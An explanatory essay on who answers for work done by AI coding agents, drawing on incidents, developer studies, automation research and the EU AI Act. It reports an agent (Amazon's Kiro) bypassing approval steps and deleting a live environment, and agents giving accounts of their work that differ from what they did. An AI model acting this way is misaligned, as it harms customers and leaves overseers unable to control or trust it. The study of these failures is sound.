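# Human accountability for the work of AI agents: what oversight requires and why engineers need deep domain knowledge

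## Why people remain answerable for work they did not do

Human accountability for AI agents means that a person explains and defends the work an agent did, and bears the consequences. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans steps, and carries them out using tools such as a file editor or a command line, with little human input along the way. Agents have taken over more work in software engineering than in any other field, and engineers increasingly read and approve code they did not write.

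A 2025 failure at the software service sketch.dev illustrates the problem. A language model was refactoring the service's code, which means rearranging it without changing what it does. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) recounts that the model moved a block of code from one file to another and replaced "break" with "continue" along the way. Inside a loop, "break" ends the repetition and "continue" starts the next pass. The code should have logged an error and stopped, but instead it looped forever and the system crashed. An engineer had reviewed the change and let it through. Afterwards people, rather than the model, had to work out what had happened and explain it.

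Software teams put proposed code changes in a pull request, which colleagues examine before the changes join the shared codebase. They mostly look at the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. The reviewer judges the work and decides whether the team uses it, and the sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance of it. When a block of code moves from one file to another, the diff usually shows deleted lines in the first file and added lines in the second. A reader who assumes the two blocks are identical has little reason to compare them word by word, and so may miss a one-word fault like the one at sketch.dev.

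### Accountability, cause and liability

"Responsibility" commonly refers to three things, which can fall on different parties when an agent does the work. Causal responsibility concerns what made the outcome happen, and several people and machines can share it. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, answer for it and bear its consequences. It comes with a role, and someone usually holds it before anything goes wrong. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation, and statutes, contracts and courts determine who bears it.

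An outage at Amazon shows how causation, accountability and liability differ. In December 2025, engineers at the company's cloud division let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and the agent deleted and rebuilt the environment. Customers in China lost a cost-reporting service for 13 hours. The Stack reports that Kiro had bypassed approval steps, and that Amazon attributed the incident to user error and misconfigured access controls, since an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. Amazon both makes Kiro and runs the service, so it has a stake in that finding. The agent's action, the engineer's grant of permissions and the access controls all contributed to the outage, though how much each contributed is debatable. Accountability is less debatable, since the engineer who started the agent owed colleagues an explanation and Amazon owed one to its customers.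 As for liability, a customer who had lost money would almost certainly have had to seek compensation from Amazon, subject to the terms of their contract, to which neither the engineer nor the agent is a party.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, is blunter about the same outage. It argues that the engineer who lets the tool run is at fault, just as someone would be who deleted two lines of code by hand and crashed a server. The comparison is sound for accountability but weaker for cause, because a text editor carries out the keystrokes it receives, whereas Kiro took a step that the engineer may never have had in mind. The engineer can therefore be answerable for the outage without having done the same thing as a person who types the deletion.

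The distinction matters because organisations can shift from one sense to another. Amazon's retail site had several severe outages in a single week of March 2026, one of them lasting six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Amazon may well be right about the cause, but its reply doesn't establish who had the duty to catch the error, or whether that person had any real chance of doing so.

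People remain answerable for an agent's work partly because the agent cannot bear consequences in the sense that accountability requires. It can explain its work on request, often fluently, but it has no post, licence, savings or reputation of its own to lose. People also choose the agent's goal, grant its permissions and accept its result, and others rely on that acceptance when they put the code into use. This does not show that the last person to click "approve" should carry the whole burden. One reader of Schneier's post was surprised that the sketch.dev team had relied on a manual review to confirm that the refactoring was correct. If that criticism is fair, it applies to whoever designed the process at least as much as to the reviewer.

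Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, discusses the same failure in *Let AI Dangle*. People reviewed, merged and deployed the code, but he contends that no one took responsibility at any of these steps for how the model interpreted its task. He describes a reviewer who glanced at a large diff and missed a critical change.

### The duties of an oversight role

Oversight covers everything a person does before, during and after an agent's run to keep its work acceptable. The person overseeing the agent has a duty to interpret the evidence, challenge the decision and answer for the outcome.

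Interpreting the evidence means working out what the agent's material establishes. An agent may hand over a diff, a set of passing tests, a summary and a trace, which is the log of its actions and stated reasoning. Each of these can mislead. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, explains that when one model writes both the code and the tests, the tests cover what the model produced, which may not match the requirements. So passing those tests doesn't show that the code does what was required. Reviewers also fail to interpret the evidence when, as LeadDev describes, they match code to familiar patterns and skip the harder reasoning about side effects, edge cases and business rules.

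To challenge the decision, the reviewer has to treat the agent's proposal as possibly wrong and act on that. The reviewer can ask why the agent chose this approach, demand a test that the work could fail, send the work back, or refuse it. This takes authority and time as well as understanding. It would be odd to count a review as oversight if the reviewer sees the flaw but has no power to stop the release.

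The accountable person must still answer for the outcome after release. They have to explain what happened and why the work looked acceptable at the time, and accept the consequences, such as a repair, an apology or the loss of some authority. This duty applies even when nobody was careless. In a public account of a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the faulty change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. The bug kept discarding the model's record of its earlier reasoning, so the tool continued with less and less memory of why it was doing what it did. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug occurred where three parts of the system met, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. To explain such a failure, somebody had to know how those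 parts affected one another, because a list of approvals would not have shown the cause.

An agent could also draft the explanation. *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* objects that a person discovers whether the explanation fits the evidence by writing the incident report. If a language model generates the text, nobody has to confront the evidence that does not fit. The objection holds against people who hand over the thinking as well as the writing. An engineer who works out the cause and then uses a model to tidy the prose still fulfills the duty to explain.

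### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The difficulty with these duties is older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it for process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates this more concretely as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

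Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person, and the operator may get little support in doing them. They consist of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

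Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching automatic controls may have become a novice again. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and unusual action is needed, so they need more skill and a lighter load than average, but automation has not given them either.

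She makes the same case for knowledge. People retrieve what they use often, and they acquire working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. She thinks classroom teaching without practice does not stick because the learner has no framework that gives it meaning. The operators who monitored the automated plants of 1983 had once run such plants by hand. She reports some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form, so someone who has to step in suddenly acts on minimal information. Manual operators would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

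Bainbridge gives several reasons why an operator cannot simply watch and call an expert when something looks wrong. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone must still notice when the alarm is broken. The expert on call will be no better prepared, having had no more practice than anyone else.

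Monitoring also has a deeper problem, and this part of her argument bears most directly on agents. She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The designers installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors, more quickly and by more exact criteria, no human can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to identify the bad ones.

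Monitoring an automated system is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to gain or keep the qualities that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's argument is built on earlier studies, not an experiment, and not all of it applies to code review. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, applies it to white-collar work in which agents act and a person monitors them, and it broadly fits. Code review differs from watching a dial on which nothing happens, because the text stays still and the reviewer can read it twice and run it. Bainbridge herself allows that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her points about manual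 timing and the half-hour limit on attention therefore apply less to review. Her points about knowledge still apply in full, because understanding of a codebase also grows through use and feedback. And when agent-written code fails in live use, the engineer on call is in nearly the same position as her plant operator, since both must take over at short notice a system that somebody else has been running.

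### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic found the same worry among its own staff when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). The company calls the problem the "paradox of supervision" because using its model Claude effectively requires supervision, and supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by overusing AI.

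The interviews suggest how engineers' skills might waste away. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that isn't needed for the fix, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses much of this learning. One respondent worried less about personal skill than about oversight, because losing these skills would mainly make it harder to use AI safely on important tasks. Another expected a future role to include "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

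The paradox differs slightly from Bainbridge's irony. Her operator rarely intervenes and loses skill between interventions, while an engineer who supervises agents may review code all day and get plenty of practice reading it. The paradox therefore also assumes that reading and approving code is not enough to maintain the understanding gained from writing and debugging it. That is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish it. They record what employees feared and did not measure skill loss, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. The employees also worked at a company that makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous.

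Some of the engineers rejected the premise or its importance. One admitted to losing skill but expected it to come back if it were ever needed. Another said that getting rusty would matter only if engineers returned to the old way of coding, which they would not. Others compared the change to the move from managing a computer's memory by hand to high-level languages that do it automatically, a loss of knowledge that most programmers have happily accepted. This is the best reply to the paradox, and it would succeed if engineers could rely on agents as they rely on a compiler, the program that translates their code into machine instructions, whose output nobody approves line by line. Anthropic's staff could not do that in August 2025, when more than half said they could "fully delegate" only between 0 and 20% of their work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is dated,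 but whether engineers can fully delegate is still the right test. As long as a team requires a named person to approve an agent's work, it relies on that person to tell good work from bad.

Approvals may no longer reflect any such ability. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues had become so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", though that is one person's impression of one company. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes a much stricter standard once set by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely on AI tools, who would not commit code that he could not explain exactly to somebody else. The essay adds that advocates of AI coding have since moved away from that standard. An engineer who meets it and one who skips the review both leave a name beside an approved change, so the sign-off alone does not show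 whether the engineer understood the code.

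## From writing code to supervising agents

Overseeing an agent starts before it writes anything and ends with a sign-off. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studies this process through interviews with 17 experienced developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents at work, 12 of them daily. Most earlier research on oversight was either theoretical or tested how well people spot mistakes in AI output under controlled conditions, so it showed little about what developers do with agents on an ordinary working day.

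The sample is narrow. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, partly because people at other firms were wary of discussing proprietary work. Most of the developers interviewed were heavy users at well-resourced companies who rarely had to think about what an agent cost to run. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run, which helps explain why their answers follow that sequence. The study relies on what developers said about their habits, and nobody observed them at work.

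Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

### Before the run

The researchers use "a priori control" to mean the limits and standing instructions that a developer gives an agent before assigning it a task. The developer may decide how much the agent can do without asking, forbid certain code libraries, or list things it must never delete. Some developers also maintain a file in the codebase that explains the project to the agent, and one called this file "the most important asset".

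This form of oversight aims to keep the agent within known boundaries, so it is only as good as the developer's idea of what might go wrong. The overly broad permissions that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage would be a failure of such oversight.

Control in advance also fails when developers can't configure the agent or don't try to. Several participants felt they had little say over how an agent worked. They mostly relied on the prompt for each task and neglected standing instructions, although more experienced users thought those instructions determined the quality of the result. One developer used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. Another used an agent that a different team had installed, and assumed that team had picked the model too. He still had to judge the agent's output, even though other people had decided what it could do.

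In "co-planning", the developer and the agent work out the approach to a task before the agent starts on it. They may draft a plan and revise it over several rounds, with the developer asking why the agent chose two classes or a certain folder layout. If the agent keeps misunderstanding, the developer may write the crucial code by hand and let the agent build around it. Developers also split large tasks into small ones that touch few files and that they can test separately.

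Planning helps prevent agents from filling the gaps in a request with their own decisions. One participant, who said he had learned this from bad experience, described agents that make an important technical choice in one part of a project and contradict it hours later in another. Making such choices early also leaves less to fix at the end.

It is hard to know how much to spell out for an agent. One developer found herself telling an agent to use Python when the language seemed obvious to her. Another gave the example of planning a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may hard-code that stop, whereas a good solution would also let the user set its length. Agents can also miss unwritten requirements for security, speed or ease of maintenance. A developer has to notice these gaps to fill them, so even planning draws on knowledge of the system.

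### During and after the run

Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions or stated reasoning as it works and stepping in when it goes wrong. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or departs from the plan, monitoring should catch it before the mistake grows. The developers in the study rarely did this. Most made no special effort to read the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked mostly skimmed. Developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

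Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the size of the tasks explains this. For production software, participants usually gave agents small, well-defined tasks, which one developer estimated took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". There was little to watch, so it was easier to wait for the result. A few participants described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, either because they were building prototypes or because they were especially advanced users.

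Developers who do monitor an agent can still be misled, because its account of what it is doing can differ from what it does. One participant estimated that this happened about 10% of the time and said the agent's confident tone hid the errors. Correcting an agent mid-run is also unreliable. Another participant found that supplying the missing context did not bring the agent back on course, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

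Participants talked most about review after the run. The developer reads the diff, runs tests, tries out the feature or asks another model to judge it, and then corrects the work or sends it back. The aim is to catch faults such as unhandled edge cases and references to classes that don't exist in the codebase.

How closely developers checked the agent's code depended on what it was for. One who only wanted a prototype for a demo was happy to let the agent "run wild". Another, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line. He expected to be accountable for it in meetings, where the people deciding how to integrate his code would rely on him to know exactly how it worked and to answer their questions.

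Developers struggle to review an agent's code because they did not write it. One participant described her understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level", and she once spent a long time on a font-size change. Each correction also requires another review, because the agent may have altered other parts of the code while making it. With so much to read, developers took shortcuts, such as relying on test results instead of reading the code.

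### Waiting in place of watching

Developers may have seldom monitored their agents because the tasks were short. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would monitor more during longer tasks. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they did it. They started from Sheridan's model of how humans supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, the supervisor plans the work, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

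Park and colleagues settled on seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Teaching mostly happens during planning, because a plan written in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. The rest of it is the follow-up prompt the developer writes after a review finds a fault. If the fault is small, the developer may fix it by hand instead, and then review the work again.

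The notable addition is waiting, which developers insisted was different from monitoring. They left an agent running while they planned the next task, supervised another agent or did something unrelated, in one case watching YouTube. Some alternated between reading the agent's output and leaving it to run. In the 2025 interviews, runs were often too short to need watching, whereas these developers had agents that could work long enough for them to walk away. The two groups and their tools differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Bainbridge's point about how soon people lose attention when monitoring. When developers watch less of the run, oversight depends more on the plan and the review.

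The last stage of Sheridan's model, in which the supervisor learns from experience, changes too. These developers also wrote what they had learned into instruction files and project documents, which can help with the next task even if the developer forgets the lesson.

For evidence from a wider group, Park and colleagues studied 102 Reddit threads that developers posted between May and August 2026. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 366 passages about review and only 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers had also used a language model to find threads with a lot of discussion about supervision.

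Developers in the threads describe delegating parts of the supervision too. Some have one company's model check code written by another's, expecting the two to miss different errors. One set up agents to detect when another agent was stuck and help it. Others use hooks, which are pieces of code that run automatically at a fixed point, for instance to test the program after every edit. One developer explained that an agent may give a written instruction less weight as other material accumulates, whereas a hook runs every time. Hooks partly address the lack of control that developers complained about in the earlier interviews, though somebody still has to decide what each hook should check.

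A developer in one thread says careful planning lets agents run "for days without interruption", but nobody checked such claims. The framework describes how people supervise agents but doesn't test which arrangement catches more faults. The 19 developers had also seen Sheridan's model before they drew their own, which may have influenced their drawings.

Some practitioners think people should step back from the agent's run. In the conference keynote *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) gives agents an "inner loop" of investigating, implementing and verifying. Engineers keep the "outer loop", where they set constraints, sample the output, maintain an audit trail and decide whether the work ships. Osmani accepts that agents can ship more than people can review. He also warns that long runs contain many unrecorded decisions, which makes it very hard to reconstruct later why the agent acted as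 it did.

These two observations are in tension. A team can use sampling to estimate roughly how often its agents go wrong, but an engineer who has to explain a particular failure needs to understand the specific change behind it, which nobody may have sampled. Osmani proposes having agents produce evidence as they work and having a person judge that evidence before release. That may well be the best available arrangement for long runs, but it leaves the engineer answering for work they know mainly through that evidence.

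### How far the work has moved

Developers are unreliable judges of how AI changes their working time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools have changed since, but the result is a good reason to keep developers' self-reports separate from data recorded by their computers.

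In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its employees, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Most felt they could fully delegate a fifth of their work or less, and even that share may include tasks that needed a light check. So a person still directed or checked much of the work they did with Claude. One engineer estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job.

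The respondents were not a random sample. About half responded to posts on internal message channels. The rest were among 207 employees whom the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. Employees also had to remember how they had worked a year before.

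Anthropic's usage data, which do not depend on anyone's memory, come from 200,000 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code in February and August 2025. Between those months, the average length of the longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a transcript, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command, rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript. Staff also gave the agent more substantial work. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 9.9%. The samples show how the mix of work changed, but not the total amount of work.

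The transcripts support the claim that people intervene less often during a session, which is narrower than Anthropic's conclusion that Claude needs less oversight than before. Counting messages leaves out the time an engineer spends thinking about a plan beforehand or reading the diff afterwards. Of the four forms of oversight in the interviews at Microsoft and elsewhere, the message count captures some of the planning and mid-run correction but hardly any of the review.

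These figures are also more than a year old. Osmani quotes a 2026 report by the software company Sonar, which estimates that 42% of committed code was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted. That figure combines code that an agent wrote alone with code that a person wrote with a lot of help, and it doesn't measure how much of the code anyone reviewed.

Vella and Blincoe looked beyond the companies that build AI models. They surveyed 158 professional software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, and 95 people answered both surveys. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, though this figure does not show how much less.

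The evidence that their time went into checking is weaker. Engineers rated how long six tasks took on a five-point scale, where three meant about as long as without AI. Only reviewing code averaged above three, at 3.15. Among those who answered both surveys, no single task changed by a statistically significant amount. But when the researchers grouped reviewing, testing and debugging together and compared them with designing, writing and restructuring code, the gap in favour of checking grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a moderate shift.

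Vella and Blincoe suggest that the usual categories miss much of the new work. An engineer who reads a suggestion, rejects it and rewrites the prompt may not think of this as "reviewing code". The researchers propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI tool, evaluating its output and correcting it. Engineers' written answers support the idea. One describes the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". But the researchers developed the category from these answers and have not yet tested it, so it is still unclear whether this is a separate kind of work or a new mix of familiar tasks.

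In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their mental load, concentration or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Loss of concentration was the most common complaint. Several said their work moved faster, but writing a prompt, waiting and then judging the result kept breaking their focus.

The survey probably makes the tools look better than they are, because it left out engineers who had stopped using them. Its participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and its second round came before the more autonomous agents that others have since described. It therefore covers an early stage of the move to supervision and relies entirely on engineers' own impressions.

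Those impressions can be checked against project records. Vella and Blincoe cite a study by Xu and colleagues that compared activity in open-source projects before and after Copilot arrived. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code but wrote 19% less original code. Overall productivity rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more.

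## What a person needs in order to be fairly held accountable

Suppose a software team requires one engineer to approve forty agent-written changes a day. If she does nothing else for eight hours, she has twelve minutes for each. One of the changes she approved brings down the company's payment system. Her colleagues can reasonably ask her to explain what happened, but whether they can fairly blame her depends on what she was able to know and do in those twelve minutes.

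Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can do something about a risk), epistemic access (she knows about the risk and the remedy), self-control (she is able to act on that knowledge) and fitting intentions (she wants to act on it).

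On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. To do the job well, she also needs fitting intentions. So an engineer who knowingly approves a dangerous change out of spite is fully responsible, though useless as a safeguard. A conscientious engineer who had no way of seeing the fault is not responsible for it, even though she approved the change.

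### Forty approvals a day

Causal power means that the engineer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She must be able to stop a change by rejecting it. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give someone influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Rejecting a change would be a pseudo-option if her manager always overruled her, or if the change went live before she looked at it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. Rejecting a change is still a real option even if it delays the release and annoys her colleagues.

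That distinction becomes harder to draw the more a person stands to lose by using an option. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. An engineer is in a similar position if rejecting an agent's work counts against her in her annual appraisal. She can still reject it, but a fair judgement of her conduct has to consider the consequences she would have faced.

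Having no real choice can also make people feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out some that it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every participant's drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

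The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which doesn't settle whether it would be fair to blame them. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk. But feeling responsible affects whether accountability is useful, because organisations name an accountable person partly so that somebody will take care, and a reviewer who can only click "approve" may not feel that the outcome is hers. The results also show a trade-off between accuracy and human involvement. Participants made more accurate decisions only when the AI had left them a single option, which was always the right one in the first nine emergencies, and this was the arrangement in which they contributed least.

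Epistemic access means having sufficient knowledge of the situation. The engineer needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, and they deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because the amount of knowledge a person needs varies with the task. Twelve minutes of review may be plenty for a new label on a button but far too little for a change to how the company calculates tax, especially if she has never worked on that code. A team therefore can't use their account to determine whether forty approvals a day is too many. It would have to check for itself, perhaps by asking the engineer what some of the changes she approved do and what would happen if they failed.

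Moral philosophers usually hold that people can be to blame for their own ignorance, so requiring knowledge for responsibility doesn't automatically excuse an engineer who never opens the diff. If she had the time and means to look and chose not to, she is answerable for that choice. With forty changes to approve, each extra minute she spends on one leaves less time for the others. She may be unable to examine them all properly, but she is still answerable for choosing which ones to examine. If she spends ten minutes on the button label and two on the tax calculation, that is her own mistake, whoever set the quota.

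Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off, and conclude that such oversight is ineffective. An engineer may be in much the same state by her thirty-fifth change, though more from tiredness than boredom. People can exercise self-control even when they act quickly. Sterz and colleagues say that a factory worker who hits the stop button by reflex to save a colleague has made a real decision, so an engineer who recognises a harmless change at a glance and approves it has made one too.

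A person can lack fitting intentions without meaning harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must keep an AI tool fair to applicants and also invite only the best candidates to interview, two duties that may conflict. An engineer who checks agents' code has a similar conflict if her bonus depends on how many features the team ships. EDPS gives a much more serious example, Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

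An employer's aims can also override a person's sense of what is right. EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes making the overseer's work more motivating and satisfying. This could make fitting intentions more likely, but it would not stop an overseer with bad ones.

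Accountability can make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it if they doubt they can justify the decision. Similarly, a team that requires written reasons for rejecting an agent's work but not for approving it makes approval easier, particularly when the engineer has only a vague sense that something is wrong.

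These conditions come from conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of the proposed links, such as the effect of job design on self-control, need much more empirical research. They also warn against basing law directly on their account of moral responsibility. Their account is most useful for deciding when blame is fair. The duty to explain requires less of the engineer. Even if she had no real chance of catching the fault, she can say what she looked at, how long she had and what she assumed, and her answer may be the best evidence that forty approvals a day is too many.

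### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

If the engineer did not meet these conditions, there may be nobody else who did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do. A manufacturer is responsible for a faulty design, and an operator for using a sound machine badly. But a machine that learns can come to follow rules that no person wrote, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold them responsible if they lack control. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

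This argument applies to coding agents even if they do not learn while working, because their behaviour comes from training on data and so is hard to predict in the same way. One reply is that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine are responsible for taking the risk. The owner of an excitable dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. This reply narrows the gap considerably, since companies that use agents know that agents make mistakes. The reply is less convincing when an agent does something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

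The pull request narrows the gap further. Matthias was concerned with machines whose actions take effect directly, whereas a pull request puts a person between the agent's work and its effects. She can read the code the agent has written instead of having to predict what it will do. This helps only if she has the time and knowledge to review the code. If she doesn't, the gap remains, and her signature hides the fact that it does. The pull request also doesn't cover actions the agent takes during its run, such as deleting a live environment.

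Matthias worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish observes that somebody often gets it anyway, usually the person who was closest to the controls and had little control over what happened. She compares this human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish writes in a passage that EDPS quotes.

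One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They failed to recognise that the plane had stalled. The pilots made an error, but according to EDPS, investigators found that they had not been adequately trained to handle such a situation without automated help, and Elish argues that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. The airline and the manufacturer had far more influence over those conditions than the crew did.

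The idea can also excuse too much. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US transport safety investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention. She had brakes and a clear view of the road, and she chose to look at her phone. Blaming her seems fair, as long as Uber is blamed too. It would seem fair to blame the engineer with forty approvals in the same way if she was approving changes unread while doing something else, but not if she was working as carefully as the quota allowed.

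### When the organisation is liable

A company can be liable even if no individual did anything wrong. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if none of its staff was careless. If a company has promised its customers a working service, it also owes them something when the service fails, whatever the reason. The payment system's customers do not need to prove that the engineer was negligent. Company liability is a good practical answer to Matthias because it gives the injured party somebody to claim against. It is also fairer than making the engineer pay, since the company profits from the agents, sets the quota and can buy insurance.

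It does not fully answer his moral question, though many people would say that the company is to blame as well as liable, since it decided how much checking to pay for. The engineer still has duties of her own. She has to give an honest account of what she did, which only she can do, and she answers for her own choices, such as which changes to read closely. If she knows that she cannot review forty changes properly, she should say so before one of them fails. An engineer who warned her manager in writing and was told to carry on has done most of what anyone could ask of her. If she kept quiet because the arrangement suited her, she failed in that duty, even if the company pays all the costs.

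The company should therefore include its staff in the inquiry even though the company itself is liable. If it pays the customers without asking anyone what happened, it will probably keep the same quota.

### Three standards for reviewers

The EU's AI Act, the American rules on licensed engineers and the EDPS paper all address what an overseer needs, but in different ways. The AI Act puts the duties on companies. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people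 with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The parts of Article 14 about understanding and interpreting the system correspond to epistemic access, and those about reversing and stopping it correspond to causal power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues, who examined the text shortly before its final adoption, find little in it about fitting intentions, because the law is concerned with what people do. They call Article 14's requirements a loose collection, ranging from a very specific stop button to a vague duty to make a system's limits understandable. They expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions how much time an overseer should have, though a court might treat time as part of the support that Article 26 requires.

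Neither article is likely to help the engineer with forty approvals, because both apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit, and an ordinary coding agent usually isn't one. The EU has also postponed the duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system.

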